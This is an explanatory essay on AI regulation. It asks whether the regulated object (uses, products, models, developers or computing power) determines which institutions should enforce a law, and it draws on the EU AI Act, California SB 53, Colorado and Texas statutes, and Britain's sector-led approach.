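# Does what an AI law regulates determine which institutions it needs?

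## What can an AI law regulate, and who could enforce it?

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which the European Commission calls the world's first comprehensive AI law. Several US states, including California and Colorado, have passed narrower statutes. Each of these laws attaches duties to a regulated object, such as the use of software to judge loan applications, the software itself, or the company that wrote it. Lawmakers must choose that object and also decide who will enforce the law, which could be a new agency, an existing regulator or even private companies. The two decisions are separate in principle, but the regulated object may narrow the choice of institution.

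### Five regulated objects

A law regulates uses when using AI for a certain purpose triggers its rules. Colorado's SB 26-189, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes duties when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Product-based regulation sets requirements that an AI system must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. The European Commission explains that, under the EU AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must have risk management, logging, data controls and human oversight in place before the system reaches the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products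 already covered by EU safety law.

A law can also regulate the model, which is the trained network inside the product. The EU AI Act also requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks and fit into many products) to manage the "systemic risks" those models pose.

Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of the kind of company it is, and covers its activities as a whole. For example, California's SB 53 requires every "large frontier developer" (roughly, a big company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The statute is archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

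Finally, an AI law can regulate computing power, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run models. A US export rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows licensed exports of certain chips to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

Real statutes mix these objects. The EU AI Act, for example, regulates both products and models. Its main duties concern the system itself and must be met before sale, so "product-based" describes them better than "use-based", the label Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the Act in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their label has some basis, because a system's intended use often determines whether it is high-risk.

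### Models and systems

ChatGPT is a system, and the neural network that produces its answers is a model. The policy researcher Brundage points out in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that such products combine the network with input and output filters, tools for browsing and running code, and limits on what each account can do. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, makes the same distinction. A model is an essential component of a system but needs other components, such as a user interface, to become one.

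It can be hard to say whether a particular part belongs to an AI model or to the rest of the AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but 43 for "AI model". Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which in 2019 treated a model as a representation of the outside world. A 2024 OECD memorandum described models in five incompatible ways. California's SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is nearly how the AI Act's list of terms defines an AI *system* (European Commission, *Article 3*).

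Sun and colleagues propose a narrower test. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that uses them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this test, the model excludes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and any database the chatbot consults, but includes a small trained add-on that engineers attach to a frozen model. The status of filters is less clear. Sun and colleagues write in one place that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but elsewhere they class output filters as system components. Companies' labels do little to clarify the distinction. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering.

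The boundary between a model and a system helps determine who has which legal duties. If a small firm retrains part of a large company's model, EU law may treat the firm as the provider of a new model, with a model provider's duties. If the firm only connects the model to a database, it has built a system around someone else's model. A Shanghai court had to draw this distinction in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the app had led the model to produce the material.

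Model rules and system rules can also apply together. Under Recital 97, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the model rules still apply once a model is part of a system. The European Commission expects a typical AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions, to fall under both sets of rules.

Brundage agrees that regulating systems was an improvement on regulating models but doubts that "system" will remain a workable category for long. OpenAI's o3 produced different test results depending on how much computing power it had while answering, and OpenAI then built the same model into a research agent that the company could alter at any time. Brundage considers it arbitrary whether an upgraded agent would count as the same system, whereas a company is a legal entity with a mailing address. But a company's boundaries can also be unclear. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's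 affiliates to its own, presumably because a firm could otherwise stay below the revenue threshold by splitting itself up.

### Trigger, duty-bearer and duty

A trigger is the test for whether a law applies. The duty-bearer is the person or company that must then comply, and the content of the duty is what they must do. People can easily confuse these, for instance by calling a statute "model-based" when only its trigger is a property of a model.

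SB 53 uses the amount of computation in a model's training to determine which companies it covers, but some of the duties it imposes concern how those companies run themselves. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. Some of its duties concern models, such as a report with each new release. But it must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, what internal governance practices it has, and how it manages the risks of using its own models in-house.

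Laws can use the same trigger but impose different duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047, an earlier California bill with the same compute threshold as SB 53 and, after amendment, a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let the attorney general seek damages if they failed. SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires disclosure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger based on the company from the start, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, and they leave open how strict the duties should be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers other triggers, including a model's score on tests of finding software vulnerabilities and its number of commercial users.

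What triggers a law also doesn't determine who has duties under it. A use of AI triggers Colorado's law, but ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes duties for companies that build the tools as well as for those that use them. EU law calls these roles "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

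| Regulated object | Typical trigger | Usual duty-bearer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | AI influences an important decision about a person | The deployer, sometimes also the developer |
| Product or system | The system goes on the market or into service | The provider, with lesser duties for importers, distributors and deployers |
| Model | Training compute, or what the model can do | The company that trains the model or puts it on the market |
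| Developer | Revenue, or spending on AI research | The company as a whole |
| Computing power | A large rental of computing power, or a chip export | The cloud provider, chip exporter or data-centre operator |

Some of these terms are broader than they seem. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can "place a model on the market" without offering it to anyone, if it uses the model internally for a process essential to a service it sells. In AGORA's copy of the *EU AI Act* (2024), the law also covers manufacturers who sell an AI system together with their own product.

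### Who could do the enforcing

A dedicated AI agency is a public body whose main job is to regulate AI itself, across industries. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, comes close. Such a body need not stand alone. *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, compares a standalone agency with an office in an existing department and a coordinating unit in the president's executive office. The standalone agency would gather expertise in one place but cost the most to set up. The coordinating unit could not regulate directly.

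A sectoral supervisor oversees one industry, such as banking, medicine or aviation, and deals with AI when firms in that industry build or use it.

A licensing authority gives or refuses permission in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers permission at three points: before a developer trains a model, before it releases the weights, and before it lets outside software connect to the model. The paper takes the US regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as its templates. The aviation regulator, for example, approves an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture. These regulators are all sectoral supervisors, so licensing is better understood as a power that a legislature can give to many kinds of body than as a separate kind of body.

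An auditor, often a private firm, examines whether a company or product meets a standard. For some products, the EU AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are outside organisations that check whether a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private oversight bodies that the government would authorise. Auditors themselves need vetting, so an accreditation body formally recognises those that are competent and independent. Under the EU AI Act, a national "notifying authority" has the related job of designating and monitoring notified bodies.

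A law can regulate AI development through cloud providers, which rent out computing power. After workshops in 2023, Toner and Fist suggested fairly light duties for these providers, such as verifying the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and asking what they plan to do with it. They warned that heavy duties could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be harder for a regulator to monitor.

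Ordinary law enforcers can also enforce AI laws. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff notes. EU countries have market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can order their withdrawal.

### The work that somebody has to do

Whichever institutions a government picks, someone has to identify who the law covers, set standards, obtain information, test models or products, decide what may go ahead, enforce the rules and respond to incidents. The regulated company may do these tasks itself, as it often does under SB 53.

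Developers know their own compute and revenue, so they are the first to learn whether California's law, SB 53, covers them, though even they may find it hard to tell. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should include the computing power used to make artificial training data, or used in a run that failed and had to restart. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power and instead had the state's Department of Technology send them recommendations every year, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

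Each large developer writes its own safety standards and must explain how it incorporates national and international ones. It publishes reports on its website and sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from in-house use, every three months by default. The developer is also largely responsible for testing, although it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Toner and Fist had worried about developers "grading their own homework", but in 2023 they also thought it was too early to write particular tests into law, because experts had not agreed on any.

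Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the developer also keeps the decision to release a model, which a licensing regime would give to the state. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties. A developer must report a serious incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, within 24 hours.

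## Why would the regulated object affect the choice of institution?

The regulated object would affect the choice of institution by changing what the regulator has to do. The object determines, at least roughly, how many parties the law covers, who has the necessary knowledge, when a regulator has to step in, and whether the harm stays within one industry. These facts set the regulator's tasks, and some institutions are better at those tasks than others.

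### How many parties?

Very few companies can train the most capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects only a few to do so in the coming years, and only once or twice a year. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts a handful of models on the market trained with 10^26 or more operations. Far more businesses use AI to make decisions about customers or job applicants.

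What an AI law regulates can affect how many supervisors it needs, and therefore which institution could supply them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has 8 frontier developers and assigns 30 staff to supervise each one. It needs 8 × 30 = 240 people, whom a new agency could plausibly hire. Suppose it also has 40,000 deployers and gives each of them one month of an inspector's time every year. That takes 40,000 ÷ 12, or about 3,300 full-time inspectors, roughly 14 times as many people. For that many, the government would probably turn to the inspectors who already visit banks, hospitals and employers.

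Actual staffing for general-purpose models is smaller still. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

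The 14-to-1 ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspectors visit only one deployer in ten each year, they need about 330 staff-years instead of 3,300. The gap is also smaller in cost than in staff, because engineers are paid more. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so 240 of them would cost $240 million. At an assumed $100,000 each, the 3,300 inspectors would cost $330 million, about 1.4 times as much.

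### Who knows enough, and when must they act?

Governments can easily see some uses of AI, such as software that predicts whether a credit applicant will repay (Hadfield, 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). A known business uses it in a familiar process, so regulators can find it and have some idea what to look for. General-purpose models are harder to oversee because nobody can list everything people will do with them, scientists don't fully understand how they work, and the companies that build them keep their methods secret. A researcher can buy a car and take it apart, but a university can't rebuild one of the largest models to see how it behaves.

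This also makes nuclear power a poor precedent. The US military developed nuclear technology, so the first regulators knew more about it than the industry did, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out. AI companies know more about their technology than regulators do. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, add that US evaluators currently see unreleased models only with the company's agreement, which they need for each release.

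A regulator that has to learn from the companies it supervises may end up deferring to them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* uses this as an argument against a central AI regulator. But a private overseer would have to learn from the same companies, so the argument doesn't clearly favour either institution.

When a law regulates uses of AI, the regulator often lacks knowledge of the industry rather than of the software. Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, argues that no single AI agency could know enough about stock trading, medical devices, cars and pricing to regulate algorithms in all of them. He accepts that existing regulators need more data scientists and that some problems will fall outside all of their remits, as he says social media's use of algorithms already had.

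The choice of institution also depends on when the regulator has to act. A regulator can fine a company or take its system off the market after something goes wrong. *From Principles to Rules* contrasts this with measures that apply beforehand, such as a licence, compulsory insurance or a "safety case", in which the developer has to argue that its system is safe. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it can reconsider and compensate the applicant. But nobody can undo a pandemic started with a model's help, and Thomas thinks the regulator has to intervene in advance for risks of that kind.

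Advance checks need an institution that can work quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory US government testing before release. The testers could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore have little force unless the agency had the staff and tools to test every new model on time.

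Finally, some harms cross industries. Leicht observes in *AI Is Not A Product* that a model able to tutor children well may also be able to help a dangerous criminal, because both tasks draw on the same general knowledge and skill at explaining. A schools regulator would see the tutoring and the police would see the crime, but neither would be well placed to weigh the two together. That is a reason to have somebody look at effects across industries, but not necessarily to give one agency all the powers, since the people who understand pathogens and the people who understand hacking already work in different parts of government.

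### What kind of rule can the regulator write?

A government that knows less than the industry can still regulate it, but has fewer kinds of rules to choose from. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds. A technology-based rule tells firms which equipment to use or which steps to follow. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets firms decide how to reach it. A management-based rule requires firms to study their own risks, write a plan to deal with them and, usually, carry it out.

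If firms have similar operations and their technology changes slowly, the government can find a good method and prescribe it. If the government can measure results cheaply, it can set a target instead. Management-based rules are most useful when neither condition holds, because the firms then know far more than the government about how to reduce the harm.

Meat inspection is one example. US inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each meat plant to work out where contamination could occur, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records. Inspectors can read the plant's plan and records and take their own samples, but the plan doesn't need advance approval.

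In AI, the theory supports different kinds of rules for different regulated objects. Cloud providers can all verify a customer's identity in much the same way, so a government can prescribe the steps. A bank's lending decisions leave records, so a regulator can measure at least some of the results. Frontier models meet neither condition. There may be only a few developers, but their methods change quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer consider change over time as well as differences between firms when judging whether one set of steps would suit them all. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) also recommends management-based rules for general-purpose models, because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce performance standards. California's SB 53 already takes this approach by requiring safety plans.

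Each kind of rule takes different staff to enforce. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a cloud provider verifies its customers. Measuring lending results takes statisticians with access to the bank's data. To supervise a safety plan, a regulator needs people who can tell a good plan from one that merely reads well. These people don't need to know as much as the developer, according to Coglianese, but if they can't tell the difference, the plans can turn into routine paperwork.

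### A strong claim and a weak one

Political scientists say an institution that suits its problem has good "fit". Young (2002) developed the idea for environmental agreements in *Matching Institutions and Ecosystems*. An agreement on salmon, for example, can't succeed if it leaves out a government that controls part of their migration route. Dafoe (2022) applies similar reasoning to AI, and asks whether an institution covers the right territory and issues, represents the people affected, and has enough competence and influence. By these criteria, traffic safety agencies are the natural choice for self-driving cars, although they would need new methods, such as testing the driving software in simulators.

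The strong version of the claim is that the regulated object determines which institution is needed. For instance, a law on models would need a dedicated AI agency, and a law on uses would need sectoral supervisors. This claim would be false if any two governments regulated the same object, imposed similar duties and enforced them adequately through different bodies.

The claim that the regulated object fully determines the institution looks doubtful. The EU AI Act lets member states choose between a central authority and a network of sectoral ones, and *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) describes advantages of both. A central authority would build up expertise and give companies a single point of contact, while a network would have better access to knowledge of each industry but might be harder to coordinate. The fact that the Act allows both doesn't show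 that both work, and finding that out would require comparing countries.

American proposals differ in the same way. The Special Competitive Studies Project's draft *Options for an AI Governance Entity* compares three possible homes for a regulator, all of which would deal with the same object, "high consequence" uses of AI. For frontier models, Thomas wants one industry body to write and enforce the rules under a single government supervisor, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. The Cato Institute would split this work among several private bodies, including one for cybersecurity that answers to the government's cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks that answers to the health department. Because these are only proposals, they show that people can disagree about which institution suits the same object, but not that every option would succeed.

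Coglianese and Lazer describe how two US agencies require plants that handle dangerous chemicals to plan against accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration does so to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency does so to protect the public. Their rules overlap so much that one management system can satisfy both. The fact that the agencies deal with different harms does not support the strong version, because it would mean that the harm, rather than the regulated object (the plant), determines which agency is needed.

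In the weak version, the regulated object determines the regulators' tasks, and several institutions, but not all, could do them. This implies, for example, that a banking supervisor couldn't test whether a model helps people make biological weapons without hiring very different staff. The weak version would be wrong if a government could switch from regulating uses to regulating models, with equally strict duties, without changing the work its regulators do. It would also be wrong if institutions without the relevant skills did the tasks as well as those that had them.

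The weak version, that the regulated object fixes the tasks, is more defensible if it applies only once the legislature has decided what the duties are, because the tasks can change while the object stays the same. The US Department of Agriculture regulated meat plants before and after 1996, but the new rules gave its inspectors plans and records to check as well as carcasses. The US nuclear regulator still oversees power plants, but *From Principles to Rules* describes how it moved from detailed requirements towards broader principles from the 1990s onwards. Broad principles generally cost more to enforce because officials have to judge case by case.

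The institutions governments have built are not enough to test either version. Young found that badly matched institutions are common and often survive after the problem is well known, sometimes because powerful interests benefit from them. The weak version is about which institutions work, so the existence of a badly matched one doesn't refute it.

A good match between object and institution doesn't prove that the object determined the institution either, because the institution could have influenced the choice of object. Hadfield notes that the EU's original 2021 proposal followed familiar methods of product safety regulation. A legislature may choose to regulate products because it already has product inspectors. The harm could also shape both choices. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that regulators should generally choose what to regulate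 based on what AI systems do and with what consequences. A government that took this advice might choose both its object and its institution because of the same harm.

### One loan assistant, five objects

A bank might build an assistant to recommend which loan applications to approve. The bank would rent access to a general-purpose model from an AI company and run the rest of the software on a cloud provider's computers. A law could regulate any of the five objects, and that choice would affect who must comply and what the regulator needs to find out.

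| Regulated object | Who must comply | What the regulator must know | Who already knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The bank | Lending law, how the bank treats applicants, and how far its staff rely on the assistant | The bank and, in large part, the banking supervisor |
| Product | The bank, as provider of its own system | How accurate the assistant is, how the bank tested it, and whether staff can overrule it | The bank's software team, with gaps where it relies on the AI company |
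| Model | The AI company | What the model can do, including things no bank would ask of it | The AI company's engineers |
| Developer | The AI company | How the company makes decisions, protects its models and uses them in-house | The AI company's managers and safety staff |
| Computing power | The cloud provider | Who is renting large amounts of computing power, and why | The cloud provider for the customer and the amount, the customer for the purpose |

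If the law regulates the use, the banking supervisor starts with an advantage, but it still needs a definition of fairness. Dafoe explains that common definitions conflict unless the software predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rates. In an invented example, two groups have 100 applicants each, and 20 people in the first and 40 in the second would fail to repay. The assistant marks 20 people in the first group as risky, 16 of them correctly, and 40 in the second, 32 of them correctly. In both groups, it identifies 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of its warnings are right. But it wrongly marks 4 of the 80 reliable borrowers in the first group, or 5%, and 8 of the 60 in the second, or 13%. Unless its predictions become perfect, the bank can't make those error rates equal without making one of the other two rates unequal. Knowledge of banking helps a supervisor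 see the problem, but somebody still has to decide which kind of equality the law requires.

If the law regulates the product, a tester can learn a lot by giving the assistant made-up applications, without seeing inside the model. Coglianese thinks performance standards may work in cases like this, where a regulator can observe and test the larger system around the algorithm. The bank depends on the AI company for whatever testing can't reveal. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, notes that the EU AI Act requires model providers to give information to the businesses that build on their models.

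A law on models could still create work for the bank. Hadfield proposes a national register of the most advanced models, and would penalise commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is on it. Banks already do a similar check before opening an account for a company. Under her scheme, the bank would help enforce a law whose main duties fall on its supplier, and the government would need fewer inspectors.

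Regulating the whole AI company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would cover matters that the bank never sees. Leicht points out that product rules don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. A regulator supervising the whole company has to examine its management and internal controls. Banking supervisors do this routinely, so their methods might be more useful here than their knowledge of loans.

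A law on computing power is the least related to lending. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that computing power is easier for governments to detect than data, algorithms or trained models. But the bank probably rents too little computing power to interest a regulator. The AI company's training runs are much more likely to exceed a threshold, and may happen in another company's data centre.

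The knowledge a regulator needs can also be split between the companies. Suppose the AI company updates its model, and the assistant starts to reject twice as many self-employed applicants. The bank's lending records would show the change, but the bank might not know why it happened. The AI company could find the cause more easily but might not know that anything had gone wrong, and the cloud provider would probably not notice the change.

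## If uses of AI are regulated, are existing sectoral supervisors enough?

A sectoral supervisor can regulate AI without waiting for an AI law. In Britain, the bank with the loan assistant already needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to lend to consumers and has to treat them fairly. If the assistant rejects people for bad reasons, the FCA can apply the same rules it would apply to a careless loan officer.

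### How existing law covers AI

The FCA's powers come from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which bars firms from providing certain financial services without authorisation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the system. The FCA's principles set out results that firms must achieve, and senior managers are personally responsible for achieving them. The FCA also publishes guidance on how to comply. Firms have good reason to follow it, because if something still goes wrong, a regulator will often ask them only to fix the problem rather than punish them.

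Inspectors mostly check the firm's own controls. For the loan assistant, the FCA might ask which manager approved it, how the bank tested it, and what staff did when complaints rose. The FCA can ask these questions without a legal definition of AI.

Some supervisors cover one kind of activity in every industry. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law wherever an organisation handles personal data. It fined Clearview AI £7.5 million for collecting data for facial recognition, under a law that doesn't single out AI. Reed and colleagues also describe a Dutch case in which the tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection authority held the tax authority responsible for using the system and acting on the results, despite its argument that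 no human had decided to discriminate.

### Britain's plan and its price

The UK government made this approach national policy in a 2023 white paper, which set out five principles for regulators to apply within their existing remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. A central support function would monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps and help regulators apply the principles consistently. Ministers planned no new legal duties for businesses, but they did plan to require regulators by law to "have due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time.

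The government also considered a single AI regulator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) puts the cost of that option at about £7.6 billion over ten years, against £387 million for the government's preferred plan. The breakdown shows that very little of the difference comes from the choice of institution, so these figures do not settle the matter in favour of existing supervisors.

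| Cost over ten years (£ million) | Existing regulators with central support | Single AI regulator with EU-style rules |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up and running the regulators | 132 | 385 |
| Businesses reading the rules | 5 | 34 |
| Businesses complying with the rules | 202 | 6,664 |
| Lost profit from banned systems and closures | 48 | 484 |
| Total | 387 | 7,567 |

The single regulator accounts for only 5% of the cost of the option that would create it. The department assumed a setup cost of £17.5 million and a staff of 300 at £106,000 each, plus 10% to allow for optimism, which comes to £34.9 million a year. Nearly all the rest is the cost to businesses of following rules copied from the draft EU AI Act. Existing supervisors could have enforced those rules too, and a new regulator could have enforced lighter ones, but the department priced neither combination. Its estimate therefore reflects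 the cost of strict rules more than the cost of a central regulator.

Several of the inputs were also guesses. For example, the department assumed that complying with the preferred plan would cost each affected business 10% as much as complying with the EU-style rules. It expected the stricter option to prevent the most harm to consumers but put no monetary value on that harm, so the totals can't show which option was better overall.

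The plan relied on existing regulators needing few extra people. The department identified 61 regulators whose remits might include AI risks, assumed an average of 300 staff at each, and allowed for a net increase of 0.3%. That is about 55 people (61 × 300 × 0.003), less than one per regulator. The central function would have another 50. In its February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. At the department's own staff costs, that would pay for one person at each of the 61 regulators for about a year and a half.

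### The case for using supervisors

A single British regulator would be spread thinly across the businesses that use AI. The department estimated that about 432,000 UK businesses had adopted AI by 2020, compared with roughly 3,000 that supplied it. A central regulator with 300 staff would have more than 1,400 of these adopters per employee. Even if it dealt only with the 40% that had developed AI in-house, it would have nearly 600 per employee. The FCA alone is more than ten times the size of the proposed regulator.

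Supervisors also know what good work in their industry looks like, which may become more useful as AI improves. Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should generally have to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already takes this approach, with safety principles based on a "careful and competent" human driver. Most jobs have no agreed measurements to test against, so somebody who knows the profession has to judge. A medical regulator can find doctors to assess an AI system's diagnosis, while a general AI agency would have to borrow them.

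Relying on existing sectoral supervisors can work well where supervision was already strong. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission, told Parliament in February 2026 that healthcare is well regulated, so her commission can work with the health regulators on AI and discrimination. The transcript appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment, also credits the sector-led approach with several new initiatives suited to their contexts.

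Existing supervisors also have powers they can use immediately. The ICO could investigate Clearview straight away, whereas a new agency would first need a statute, offices and staff. But most of these powers apply only after something has gone wrong. At the same hearing, the ICO's William Malcolm said that organisations must consult his office about some high-risk data processing, but that it has no veto. Stephenson's commission can't approve or refuse new AI products either. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this arrangement three weeks later, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said the government treats AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to the internet than to a medicine, and enforces most rules after release.

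### Colorado and Texas without supervisors

A use-based law doesn't have to rely on sectoral supervisors. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess the impact of their systems. The state attorney general alone would have enforced it.

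That law never took effect. Colorado's legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with the narrower SB 26-189, which has not yet taken effect and also leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

Texas took a similar course. HB 1709, filed in December 2024, would have placed duties of care on companies that build or use high-risk AI systems, again with the attorney general as enforcer, but it did not pass. Its sponsor introduced a lighter bill, HB 149, which the governor signed in June 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law mainly bans certain intentional abuses, such as building or using AI to discriminate unlawfully.

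An attorney general can enforce one law across every industry, so a lender and a landlord face the same rule and few uses fall outside it. But attorneys general don't routinely inspect companies. They usually learn of a problem from a complaint, and a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never find out that a program was involved.

Even these laws left some work to supervisors. Colorado's 2024 Act treated insurers as compliant if they followed the state insurance commissioner's rules on algorithms, and banks as compliant if their examiners already applied equivalent standards. In Texas, once a court has found a violation, the attorney general can recommend that a licensing agency suspend the offender's licence or impose a further penalty. Colorado's 2024 Act and Texas's HB 1709 never came into force, so neither state has tested the broader approach.

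### Uses that nobody supervises

The clearest weakness of relying on existing supervisors is that some uses of AI fall under none of them. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, met this problem when it investigated the social network X over illegal images made with Grok, an AI chatbot. Reed and colleagues explain that Ofcom could examine whether X had protected its users from encountering the images, but not how the separate Grok service created them. The Online Safety Act covers search engines and services on which users share content with each other, so a chatbot that is neither may fall outside it.

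Narayan accepted that this was a potential gap and said the government was seeking powers in another bill to close it. Parliament can fix gaps in a regulator's remit this way, but someone has to notice them first, and legislation can be slow. Stephenson pointed out that British police first used live facial recognition in 2016 and that the government was only starting to look at regulating it ten years later. A Commons committee asked for an analysis of the gaps in 2023, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs its successor, raised the request again with Narayan in 2026.

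Government is another weakly supervised user of AI. Stephenson said HMRC, the tax authority, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, the person had not left permanently. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland but returned by land through the Republic of Ireland, so the travel records showed only the departure. The fault may have been the data more than the AI, but a regulator that inspected benefit systems the way health regulators inspect hospitals might have caught it earlier.

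The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls the UK's legal protections "patchy and confused" and says no single body coordinates them. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator. The gaps alone don't prove that Britain needs a new regulator, since Parliament could assign chatbots to Ofcom and benefit systems to another body. But a country that relies on sectoral supervisors needs to make someone responsible for finding the uses of AI that none of them covers.

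### Uneven skills and inconsistent rules

Supervisors differ greatly in their resources. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the committee that Ofcom employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, more people than the government had planned for its entire central function. Stephenson's commission has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut. It is responsible for discrimination law across Great Britain, so any employer or lender whose AI discriminates could fall within its remit. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, argues in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (Holmes, 2026) that sector regulators lack the capacity, expertise and enforcement tools to regulate AI. Ofcom's staffing suggests that he overstates the problem for at least one regulator.

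Lack of money is only part of the problem. Finance has some of Britain's best-funded supervisors, yet Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that they were not doing enough about AI. HFW's *AI in financial services* reports that the committee criticised their "wait-and-see approach". Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, had told the committee that their existing framework offered enough protection. Hiring more engineers would not resolve this disagreement about whether to act before harm appeared.

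Separate supervisors can also make inconsistent demands. A bank that scores borrowers with AI has to satisfy data protection law, equality law and financial rules. Reed and colleagues add that monitoring required by one regulator can produce evidence of a breach that concerns another. For example, if a bank's checks for the FCA reveal bias, the bank can no longer tell the ICO that it didn't know, which may discourage it from checking thoroughly.

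But uniform rules have drawbacks too. Reed and colleagues also criticise the EU AI Act for imposing detailed processes that may suit credit scoring but not moderating online content. Some inconsistency between supervisors reflects differences between industries. Inconsistency is harder to defend when two regulators judge the same system by conflicting standards.

### What the user of an AI system can't see

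A bank may not know why its loan assistant goes wrong, because some risks arise when the AI company trains the model or another firm adapts it. Those firms may keep what they know confidential or not know about the problem themselves, and some risks appear only when the system's parts operate together. Reed and colleagues conclude that rules aimed only at users are unlikely to work well, because they hold users responsible for risks they can neither understand nor control.

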